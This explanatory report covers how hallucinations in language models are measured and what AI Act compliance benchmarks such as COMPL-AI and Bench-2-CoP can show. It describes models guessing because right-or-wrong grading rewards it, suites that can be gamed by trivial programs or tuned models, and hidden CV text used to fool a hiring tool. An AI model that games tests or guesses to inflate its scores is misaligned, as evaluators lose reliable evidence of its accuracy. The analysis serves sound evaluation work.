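Researchers often separate hallucinations that contradict the prompt from those that contradict outside reality. Kalai and colleagues give an example of each. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. A tester can see from the prompt alone that the answer is one. They also asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates. To check those dates, a tester needs an outside source.

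A discharge letter can be checked against the patient's record or against the patient's actual condition. Checking it against the record counts only the mistakes the tool introduced, because a letter that faithfully repeats an error in the record passes. Checking it against the patient's condition also catches errors carried over from the record, so it shows what the patient is exposed to. The tool's provider would prefer the first result, but a hospital needs both, because it also has to know how often errors in its records lead to errors in the letters.

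Some statements have to be checked against an expert opinion, with a date and reasons. For example, whether a patient can safely drive again in two weeks is a matter for a doctor's judgement. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, uses marking criteria written by physicians.

### Errors that leave no false sentence

Checking each claim finds only some of the ways in which a letter can mislead.

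| In the letter | Problem | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| A dose of 200 mg, where the record has 100 mg | False claim | A check of each claim |
| No mention of a penicillin allergy | Omission | A list of facts that the letter must contain |
| "Kidney function was normal on admission", when it failed on the third day | Misleading truth | A reader who judges the whole letter |
| "Follow-up date: not in the record" | Abstention | A search of the record for the date |

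Omissions can change a score considerably. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a question-and-answer test for coding agents. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the new model was more likely to leave out key facts. A tester who counted only false claims would have missed these omissions.

To measure how often true statements mislead, the tester can give only the letter to doctors who have not seen the record and ask them what state the patient's kidneys were in at discharge. The error rate is the share of wrong conclusions.

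Abstentions should be counted separately. Declining to give a follow-up date is correct if the record contains none and an omission otherwise. Counting all abstentions as errors encourages developers to build tools that make things up, while ignoring them would give a perfect score to a tool that never answers.

### Short-answer tests

The cheapest method is to ask questions that have one short answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind that Artificial Analysis built, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering.

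An AI agent drafts questions from authoritative sources, then rewrites or removes those that are ambiguous or too easy. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The model under test answers without web search or documents. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model then compares the answer with the reference and assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coal coke to one decimal place:

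| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct |
| "25" | Partially correct |
| "28.0" | Incorrect |
| "I'm not certain" | Not attempted |

Such a test is easy to repeat and its results are hard to dispute, but its questions are deliberately hard, so the share of false answers overstates how often users would get false answers to everyday questions. It also tests only what the model can recall unaided, but the discharge tool works from the record and typically errs by misreading or omitting something in it.

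### Checking longer texts

For the letters themselves, a tester can split the text into claims and check each one:

1. Rewrite each letter as statements that make sense on their own. "He started it on Tuesday" becomes "Mr Hughes started doxycycline on 3 March."
2. Set aside greetings, opinions and advice, which need a different check.
3. Look for each remaining statement in the record or, for general medical facts, in a dated reference work.
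4. Mark it as supported, contradicted or not found.
5. Report the results by claim and by letter.

The error rate can depend heavily on how the tester splits the text into claims. "Doxycycline, 100 mg, twice a day, for seven days" could count as one claim or four. If only the duration is wrong, the error rate for that line is 100% when it counts as one claim and 25% when it counts as four. The tester should therefore write down the splitting rule and have two people apply it to the same text.

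The error rate also depends on how evaluators count claims marked "not found", which the record neither supports nor contradicts. If the record contradicts 40 of 2,000 claims and doesn't address another 60, the error rate is 2% without those 60 and 5% with them. They should count as errors for a tool that is meant to report only what is in the record, even if some of them turn out to be true. For a general chatbot, it is better to report them separately as unresolved.

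The tester should also check each letter for missing facts. Before seeing the letter, a doctor marks the facts in the record that the letter must include, and the tester checks whether they are there. This measures sensitivity, which checking only the letter's own claims can't do.

In expert review, doctors read the whole letter beside the record and mark every error and how serious it is. Ideally they don't know whether a colleague or the tool wrote the draft. They can catch true but misleading statements that every other method misses, but they are expensive and they get tired. Planting known errors in some of the letters can show how much they miss. If reviewers find 80 out of 100 planted errors, they are probably missing around a fifth of the real ones too, assuming the real ones are about as hard to spot.

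### When another model does the marking

Paying doctors to read every letter after every update would be too expensive, so testers increasingly use a language model as the judge. Jackson and colleagues compared four models and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades agreed best with human grades. GPT-5, a larger model, agreed less well, so testers shouldn't assume that the most capable model is the best judge. However, the comparison used short answers graded against a reference, and a judge that handles those well may do much worse on a page of medical prose. The chosen judge also graded other Google models, and the risk of bias towards them is greater with open-ended text than with short answers that have a reference.

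Harvey LAB-AA uses a panel of three judges, which reduces the effect of one judge's errors but helps less if all three tend to make the same error. Repeating the judgement is also worthwhile, because commercial models don't always give the same result twice.

Even a judge that agrees closely with experts can badly distort the measured error rate when errors are rare. In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 10,000 claims, of which 200 (2%) are false. The judge flags 90% of the false claims (180) and 3% of the true ones (294), so the measured error rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true rate.

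| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really false | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Really true | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

When 2% of claims are false, a judge that catches 90% of them but also flags 3% of the true claims will report an error rate of 4.7%, more than double the real one. Most of the claims it flags will be true. It will still agree with experts on 96.9% of claims, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree with them on 98%. Agreement with experts is therefore as poor a measure here as the proportion correct is for a rare cancer test. The tester needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately.

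Judge error also narrows the apparent gap between tools. With the same judge, a tool with 5% false claims would have a reported rate of 7.4%. Its true rate is two and a half times the first tool's, but its reported rate is only about one and a half times as high.

If experts have measured how the judge behaves, the tester can correct the rate:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of false claims that the judge flags, and f is the share of true claims that it flags. In the example, the corrected rate is (4.74 − 3) / (90 − 3), or 2%. This result is very sensitive to f. It would be 3.1% if f were 2%, and 0.9% if f were 4%. To estimate f to within one percentage point, experts would have to check about 1,100 true claims.

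Using the judge as a filter is usually better. Experts check all 474 flagged claims, find the 180 that are false, and then check a random 1,000 of those that the judge passed. If they find two false claims among the 1,000, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 185 to 249 false claims, or 1.9% to 2.5%. This takes fewer than 1,500 expert checks instead of 10,000, and the result no longer depends on the judge's error rates in an earlier test.

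### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that models so often invent answers because of both how they first learn language and how developers then grade them.

A model's initial training fits it to the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that producing valid text is at least as hard as the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Roughly, a model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate when it is used to sort statements this way. Models make few spelling mistakes because spelling has patterns they can learn, but birthdays have no such patterns. Each person's birthday has 364 plausible wrong dates, and if the training text mentions the right one only once or never, the model has little information to learn it from. If 20% of the birthdays in the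 training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

This result applies to models that have completed only that first stage. False answers aren't inevitable in a finished product, since a system that always replied "I don't know" would never give one.

Developers could train models to decline more often, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, while declining earns zero. A model that always guesses will therefore rank higher than one with the same knowledge that declines whenever it is unsure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that grade this way, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA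 and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few more hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards still penalise caution, and that the leaderboards should change their scoring.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it may not explain most guessing, because developers also decide how cautious a product should be. Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed very little, even though the industry still relied heavily on right-or-wrong benchmarks when it appeared, so a developer can evidently resist the incentive to guess.

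A tester working from a legal duty can avoid the problem by choosing the scoring. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a false answer −k, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k / (k + 1). Under the usual rule, k = 0, any chance of being right is enough. Jackson and colleagues set k at 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. That is far too lax for drug doses. If the hospital considers a wrong dose nine times as bad as a right one is useful, k is 9, and the tool should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

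When a test penalizes false answers, a model can score well by declining to answer. A model that declined every question would score zero under the rule that Jackson and colleagues used, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. A pass mark therefore needs a minimum share of questions answered as well as a limit on false answers. The provider should also test with the product's own instructions, because a chatbot told to be as helpful as possible may guess more than the same model did in a test that told it to decline when unsure.

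### The AA-Omniscience results of autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model. It divides the number of incorrect answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, an unusual denominator that includes partial answers and abstentions. Lucky guesses count as correct answers, so the rate counts only wrong guesses.

The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. For Opus, the net score and hallucination rate together imply that about 65% of its answers were correct. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second on percentage correct, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The best result in late October was 68%, so the table uses an assumed range of 65% to 75% correct for Astra.

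| Model | Hallucination rate | Proportion correct | False answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 65–75% (assumed) | 15–21 | 44–60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2 | 46 |

The 59% is not a share of all answers, so it does not mean that Astra is wrong more often than right. Astra may give fewer false answers than Opus, despite its higher hallucination rate, if it gets more than about 71% of the questions right. In an extreme case, a model that answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on the other five has a hallucination rate of 100%. It still makes fewer false statements than a model with a rate of 10% that answers 20 correctly, guesses wrongly on eight and leaves the other 72 unanswered.

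The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two models. In an invented example, each model answers 1,000 questions, and no answer is partially correct.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 500 |
| False | 236 | 20 |
| Declined | 164 | 480 |
| False answers as a share of all questions | 23.6% | 2.0% |
| False answers as a share of questions attempted | 28.2% | 3.8% |
| False answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 59% | 4% |

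P has the higher proportion of correct answers but also gives nearly twelve times as many false ones. Under the penalty rule, P is the better choice only if a false answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For the real Gemini models, the same calculation favours Argon over Carbon once a false answer does roughly four times as much harm as a right answer does good. The choice also depends heavily on what happens after a model abstains. In a hospital, a doctor looks up the answer, but a member of the public who gets no answer about a benefit deadline may miss the deadline.

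Hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely between tests. In September 2026 OpenAI published its own hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) found that this figure changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, and that the figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of figures could be correct, because the companies used different tests, but a buyer can't convert one into the other.

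Changing the questions can also have a large effect. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that model's hallucination rate in September was 15%, with 50% of answers correct. A month later it was 4%, with 48% correct. Between the two measurements, Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%. Corrections to the answer key may explain part of the difference between the two models' changes, because errors in the key inflate the rate proportionally more for a model that makes few real errors. Anyone who cites such a rate should name the version of the test.

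### Which legal duty each score could inform

| Score | Duty it could inform | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate on general questions | Risk management under the AI Act, when a provider chooses a model to build on | How the finished system performs at its own task |
| False answers as a share of all questions | The levels declared under Article 15(3), if the system's purpose is to answer such questions | Omissions, and how much harm each false answer does |
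| Share of documents with a serious falsehood | The "appropriate level" under Article 15, or "sufficient accuracy" for a medical device | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Share of required facts included | The same two duties, where an omission could hurt someone | Whether the included facts are true |
| False claims about a named person | Accuracy and rectification under the GDPR | How fast the controller corrects them, and whether they return |

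The GDPR row needs a test that measures errors about particular people. A low hallucination rate on general questions could at most help a controller argue that choosing a cautious model was one of the reasonable steps it took.

Where Article 15 applies, it covers the whole system, so 400 discharge letters checked against their records would be far better evidence than 6,000 quiz questions.

Advertising law also covers ordinary chatbots. A company that advertises "a hallucination rate of 2%" could face the objection that the FTC raised against Workado. The company's evidence could support a more specific claim, such as "The model gave false answers to 2% of 5,000 short factual questions, without web search."

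## What compliance benchmarks for generative models can and cannot show

A company that makes a hiring tool today will probably build it on a language model that someone else trained. Public test suites exist for checking such models against the AI Act, but a model's good score doesn't show that the hiring tool meets the Act's accuracy requirement. That requirement, in Article 15, applies to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model is only a component of one.

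Suppliers of general-purpose models have their own duties, which are already in force. Under Article 53 they must document the model, including the results of its evaluation, and give information to companies that build on it. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them. Their suppliers must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks and keep the models secure. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the voluntary Code of Practice that the EU's AI Office published on 10 July 2025 to help suppliers show that they comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

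Neither article contains a general duty of accuracy. A supplier that honestly reports that its model gets 40% of medical questions wrong has done what Article 53 requires on that point.

### Who has to test

Under the Act, a company that builds a system on a model is a "downstream provider". If the system is high-risk, the company is responsible for the conformity of the whole system, including the parts it didn't make.

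| | Model supplier | Maker of the hiring tool | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Document the model; for the most capable models, evaluate it and manage systemic risk | Meet Articles 9 to 15 and carry out the conformity assessment | Follow the instructions, oversee the tool and monitor it |
| Purpose to test for | No single purpose | Screening applicants, as described and advertised | Its own vacancies and applicants |
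| Access | The model and its training data | The tool, the model's outputs and the supplier's documentation | The tool's inputs and outputs |

These roles can change. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, with all the duties in the middle column. The maker of a medical tool has the same duties as the maker of the hiring tool, and must also provide the clinical evidence that device law requires. If both build on the same model, they can put the same benchmark results in their files, but the hiring tool's maker still has to find out how many suitable applicants its tool rejects, and the medical tool's maker how many sick patients its tool misses.

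Downstream providers have less access to information about a model than their responsibilities call for. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) compares two annexes of the Act. Model suppliers owe the information in Annex XI only to the AI Office and national authorities. It includes the detailed specification of the model, the training methods and the reasons for key design choices. Downstream providers get the shorter list in Annex XII, which gives a high-level description, and suppliers can withhold trade secrets. The Code of Practice largely keeps this division.

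The maker can measure its tool's sensitivity on 400 suitable applicants without knowing how the supplier trained the model. But it can't tell from outside whether the model saw a public set of test CVs in training, whether someone tampered with the training data, or when the supplier will next change the model. For this it depends on its contract with the supplier. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement that gives the maker the necessary information, technical access and help, and encourages the AI Office to recommend template contract terms. Punzi and colleagues note that the office has not yet published any, and that a small company has little bargaining power against a large supplier.

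Some of the most important tests cover the parts of a system that the maker itself controls. Paul and Nandy describe a hypothetical advisory chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Three weeks after the conformity assessment, the company rebuilds the document index, and the share of false answers to questions in the chatbot's field rises from 4% to 9%. The model has not changed, so any benchmark score that its supplier published would still be correct.

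### COMPL-AI: from "appropriate level" to 0.98

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI made an early attempt to turn the whole Act into a test suite. They sorted the Act's requirements under six ethical principles, translated them into technical requirements, and attached benchmarks to those they could measure. They ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, all now old. Getting from the Act's wording on robustness to a score takes five steps.

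1. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness and systems that are "as resilient as possible" to errors.
2. Guldimann and colleagues turn this into a technical requirement called "Robustness and Predictability". They set no level, so nothing in the suite corresponds to "appropriate".
3. They attach five benchmarks to it. One is based on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It takes 500 random questions and alters them in ten ways, for example with typos, filler words, synonyms or another dialect.
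4. The score is the proportion correct on the altered questions divided by the proportion correct on the originals, capped at 1 and averaged over the alterations.
5. The average of all five benchmarks becomes the robustness score, which feeds into an average for the principle and then into an overall score.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Mistral-7B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: Robustness | Keep its score when the wording changes | 0.98 | 1.00 |
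| BoolQ contrast set | Notice that a small change reverses a yes-or-no answer | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| IMDB contrast set | Notice that a small change reverses the verdict of a film review | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Monotonicity checks | Make consistent forecasts of quantities such as a world record, which can't fall | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Self-check consistency | Avoid contradicting its own descriptions | 0.70 | 0.87 |
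| Average | | 0.53 | 0.90 |

Mistral-7B answered 59% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly. Its robustness score of 0.98 therefore means that it answered roughly 58% correctly when the questions were altered, so a model that is wrong about two times in five gets a nearly perfect score. A recruitment tool that tosses a coin would count as robust for the same reason. All 11 models with a result scored at least 0.94, so the benchmark also barely distinguishes between them.

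Some scores on the contrast sets have the opposite problem and look too bad. The BoolQ test gives the model a passage, a question and the right answer, followed by an altered question whose answer is always the opposite. Random guessing would score about 0.5. Mistral-7B scored 0.28, which suggests that it often repeated the answer it had seen, a real but rather specific weakness.

The BoolQ test is also easy to game. A program that always reversed the answer shown would score 1.00 without reading the passage. A program that chose option A for every MMLU question would score 1.00 for robustness too, because typos would not change its answers. A developer that trained a model to raise these scores could push it towards the same behaviour.

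Averaging scores can also hide a weak result on one requirement. Mistral-7B scored 0.40 for technical robustness and safety but 0.72 overall, because it did well on privacy, copyright and harmful content. Guldimann and colleagues use a simple average because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But under the Act a provider can't offset one requirement against another, so a hiring tool that ignores corrections in a CV can't make up for that with polite output.

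Guldimann and colleagues report that every model scored 1.00 for protecting users' privacy because the test could not detect memorised personal data in any of them. They also say they can't convert scores into conclusions about compliance until compliance standards exist. They still conclude that no model they examined fully complied with the Act, mainly because developers disclosed too little about training and training data, which no benchmark score could have fixed.

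LatticeFlow AI was less careful in its publicity, announcing that COMPL-AI had found "critical compliance gaps" in DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs. The findings, on cybersecurity and bias, may well be useful to a buyer. But the duties in both areas depend on what a company builds with a model, so a score for the model alone can't prove either a breach or compliance. A European Commission spokesperson welcomed the suite at its launch, according to Tech Monitor's *LatticeFlow AI introduces EU compliance evaluation framework for generative AI*, but that welcome has no legal effect.

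ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have rebuilt the COMPL-AI suite since the 2024 paper. According to the project page, they are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy or may have leaked into training data, and they plan to cover the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter. The robustness test now uses the harder MMLU-Pro. The developers warn that old and new scores are not comparable even where the benchmark has the same name, so a claim such as "0.9 on COMPL-AI" means little without the version. The new version also has a public leaderboard, although the 2024 paper said that presenting one was not the aim.

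### Bench-2-CoP: which risks popular benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined which of the Code of Practice's concerns popular benchmarks already test. The Code lists 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine "propensities", or behavioural tendencies, such as hallucination. Prandi and colleagues used a language model to label each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with every capability and propensity the question tests.

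To choose that model, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them most closely, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It found 76% of the experts' capability labels, and 78% of the capability labels it gave matched theirs.

| Category in the Code | Questions | What lies behind the number |
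|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | More than 80% come from MMLU, where any wrong answer counts |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 96% come from one benchmark, BBQ |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | A mixture, from hard puzzles to differences between school subjects |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | Nearly all from MMLU |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 | Nearly all from MMLU |
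| Autonomy | 5 | |
| Evading human oversight, self-replication, AI research, colluding with other AI, conflict with other AI | 0 | |

A large number of benchmark questions on a topic doesn't guarantee that the topic is well tested. An exam question can show that a model doesn't know something, but it can't distinguish ignorance from a habit of inventing answers. Among the 36,258 questions on reliability, Prandi and colleagues found no systematic test of whether a model gives the same answer when asked again later, or after a small change to the input. A provider needs to know both, among other things, for Article 15.

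The total is also inflated because it includes 115,700 questions from MMLU, whose test has about 14,000. The larger figure matches the published dataset only with the inclusion of a file of 99,842 practice questions from other tests, which researchers don't use to score models.

The zeros at the bottom should also be read cautiously. If only 17 questions in 194,955 concern weapons of mass destruction, a sample of 597 will probably contain none, so the check against human experts can't show how well Gemini recognises rare categories. The choice of benchmarks matters even more. Prandi and colleagues list SecureBio, a biosecurity test, among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but their six benchmarks don't include it. Their results show that six popular general benchmarks are almost useless for judging loss of control, which few of the benchmarks' creators would dispute, but not that developers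 have no tests for it.

A suite that filled every gap in the table would still provide evidence of compliance with Article 55 rather than Article 15. Even if a supplier showed that its model doesn't help to build weapons or evade oversight, a hiring tool built on it could reject a third of suitable applicants.

### The recruitment study: 488 questions about one system

Punzi and colleagues began with a system instead of a model. With developers and compliance staff at a partner bank, they described a recruitment tool that extracts text from CVs and job descriptions, scores how well they match and draws up a shortlist. The tool uses another company's language model at several stages, and a recruiter makes the final decision. The researchers broke Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and wrote 488 guiding questions for the tool's maker to answer with evidence.

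The questions on Article 15 set no numerical thresholds. To answer them, the maker has to state the accuracy threshold it chose and the figure it treats as an appropriate level of robustness, and justify both. This is the right approach for a checklist, but like the Act, it doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how accurate and robust a system must be. Sorting some of the questions by who holds the evidence shows which ones a maker would struggle to answer.

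| Question for the maker, in short | What it can find out itself | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| What is the threshold for accuracy, and why? | Recruiters' own error rate; the harm from wrongful rejections | Nothing |
| Without a recognised benchmark, how do you justify your own? | How closely the test applications resemble real ones | Whether the model saw the test data in training |
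| What happens if a third-party system fails or changes? | Whether monitoring notices, and whether the fallback works | A fixed version, or notice of updates |
| Can hidden white text in a CV fool the tool? | The share of attacks that succeed on the complete tool | Known weaknesses of the model |
| How do you check the integrity of pre-trained components? | Little beyond looking for odd behaviour | Records of the model's origin and security |
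| Where do you keep redundant copies of critical models? | The location of its own copies, if the model is open | For a closed model, a backup service, since the maker has no copy |

An open model, whose weights anyone can download, makes several of these questions easier to answer. The maker can freeze the version, rerun its tests after any change and examine which parts of a CV affect the score. But the supplier may have to give the maker less information, because Article 53(2) exempts free and open models without systemic risk from the documentation duties.

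One checklist item misstates the law by requiring the maker's benchmark to match standards that the Commission recognises. Article 15(2) only tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks, so a maker could fail this item without breaking the Act. Punzi and colleagues illustrate the toolkit with a simplified example and have yet to try it on a working recruitment system, so nobody knows how many of the 488 questions a real company could answer, or whether answering them would improve its tool.

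### The case for compliance suites, and its limits

Building a proper test of a hiring tool means collecting and labelling thousands of applications, and a company choosing among ten models can't build ten hiring tools to compare them. COMPL-AI is free and runs with a single command, so using it to compare all ten is a sensible way to shorten the list. It can also reveal problems that suppliers don't advertise. In the 2024 results, Yi-34B Chat denied being human in only 36% of 74 scripted situations. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. An on-screen label might have satisfied that rule whatever the model said, but a company would want to know about the problem before building a customer service agent on the model.

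Supporters also hope that benchmarks will establish a minimum standard that every supplier must meet. This would be most useful for small downstream companies, which lack the money and expertise for elaborate tests. But someone with authority would have to set and justify a minimum score, and neither COMPL-AI nor the Code's list of capabilities includes one.

The main objection is construct validity, or whether the benchmarks measure what the law requires. A suite that tests only the model leaves out the applicants, job descriptions and recruiter involved in a hiring system, as well as the software that extracts the text and the instructions that the maker gives the model. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that they test the model in isolation, even for duties that apply to systems. Adding more questions of the same kind would not solve this.

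Even suitable questions can leak into training data, and developers can tune their models to them. Prandi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks. Developers have more reason to train for a compliance suite than for an ordinary benchmark, because a good score supports a claim of legality as well as a place on a leaderboard. They can do so without seeing the answers, by training on similar questions or keeping whichever version of the model scores best. A supplier could also submit a more cautious configuration than the one it sells.

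An independent body could make benchmarks harder to game by using secret questions, as NIST's evaluation programme does, and by testing the version that customers get. For hiring, it could also maintain a hidden set of realistic job applications in several languages and have makers run their complete tools on it. That would answer most of the objections, but the test would be useful only for hiring.

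The most defensible use of today's suites is to screen models before building a system. Developers have reason to look at the individual failures or choose another model if the score is bad, and to start testing the system if it is good.

### The accuracy paradox

Li and colleagues argue that pressure for better factual scores can leave other harms untouched or make them worse, which they call the "accuracy paradox". This objection is more basic because it would apply even to a perfect factual test.

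Part of the argument is that people check a model's answers less as it makes fewer mistakes, so the remaining mistakes do more damage. Suppose a model gives false answers 10% of the time and its users check 90% of all answers, catching every error they check. Then 1 answer in 100 is false and unnoticed. If a better model is wrong only 2% of the time but its users check just 30% of its answers, 1.4 in 100 are false and unnoticed. At this error rate, the better model does more harm only if users check fewer than 50% of its answers. A more accurate model can therefore do more harm, but it won't necessarily, and a provider can measure whether it does.

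The other part concerns answers that are true but slanted. Li and colleagues mention users who reported that ChatGPT promoted a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination. Whatever the cause, an answer with correct names, prices and links would pass a factual check but could still steer the buyer. A hiring tool could also slant accurate CV summaries by opening a mother's with a career break and a father's with his promotions.

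The claim that the pursuit of accuracy itself makes models more persuasive is less well supported. The evidence cited for it is an experiment in which GPT-4 could tailor its arguments to individuals and was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of cases. This is a good reason to worry about persuasion, but it doesn't show that better factual scores made the model more persuasive, and a test that compares answers with a reference doesn't reward style.

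The best reply is that the paradox is a problem for a narrow metric, not for accuracy as the AI Act uses the word. If the task is to help a recruiter choose fairly, a truthful but slanted summary fails at it, and a tester can count that as a failure. Article 14 deals separately with over-trust by requiring that the people who oversee a system can remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Li and colleagues accept that developers should keep improving accuracy, and want other safeguards alongside it.

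Both harms call for tests that include people, because a suite that tests only the model cannot measure how recruiters respond to its output. The maker could plant 20 wrong recommendations among 200 and count how many the recruiters catch, then repeat the test after each improvement to the model. It could also show two groups of recruiters the tool's summaries of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and compare whom each group invites.

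### Checking a claim that a model is "compliant"

| Ask | Be wary if |
|---|---|
| Which article, and whose duty is it? | The claim says "AI Act compliant" but names no provision |
| Did the test cover the model or the finished system? | The supplier tested only the model, and the buyer's duty concerns a system |
| For which intended purpose? | The questions come from school exams and the product screens job applicants |
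| What does the score measure, and what would a trivial program get? | Always choosing option A, or reversing the answer shown, would do well |
| Who set the pass mark, when and why? | There is only a rank or an average, or a strong result hides a weak one |
| Which version and settings did the tester use? | The supplier has since updated the model, or the suite has changed |
| Could the developer have trained on the questions or tuned the model to them? | The questions are public and nobody has tried fresh ones |
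| What did the suite leave out? | A perfect score comes from a test that can't detect the problem |
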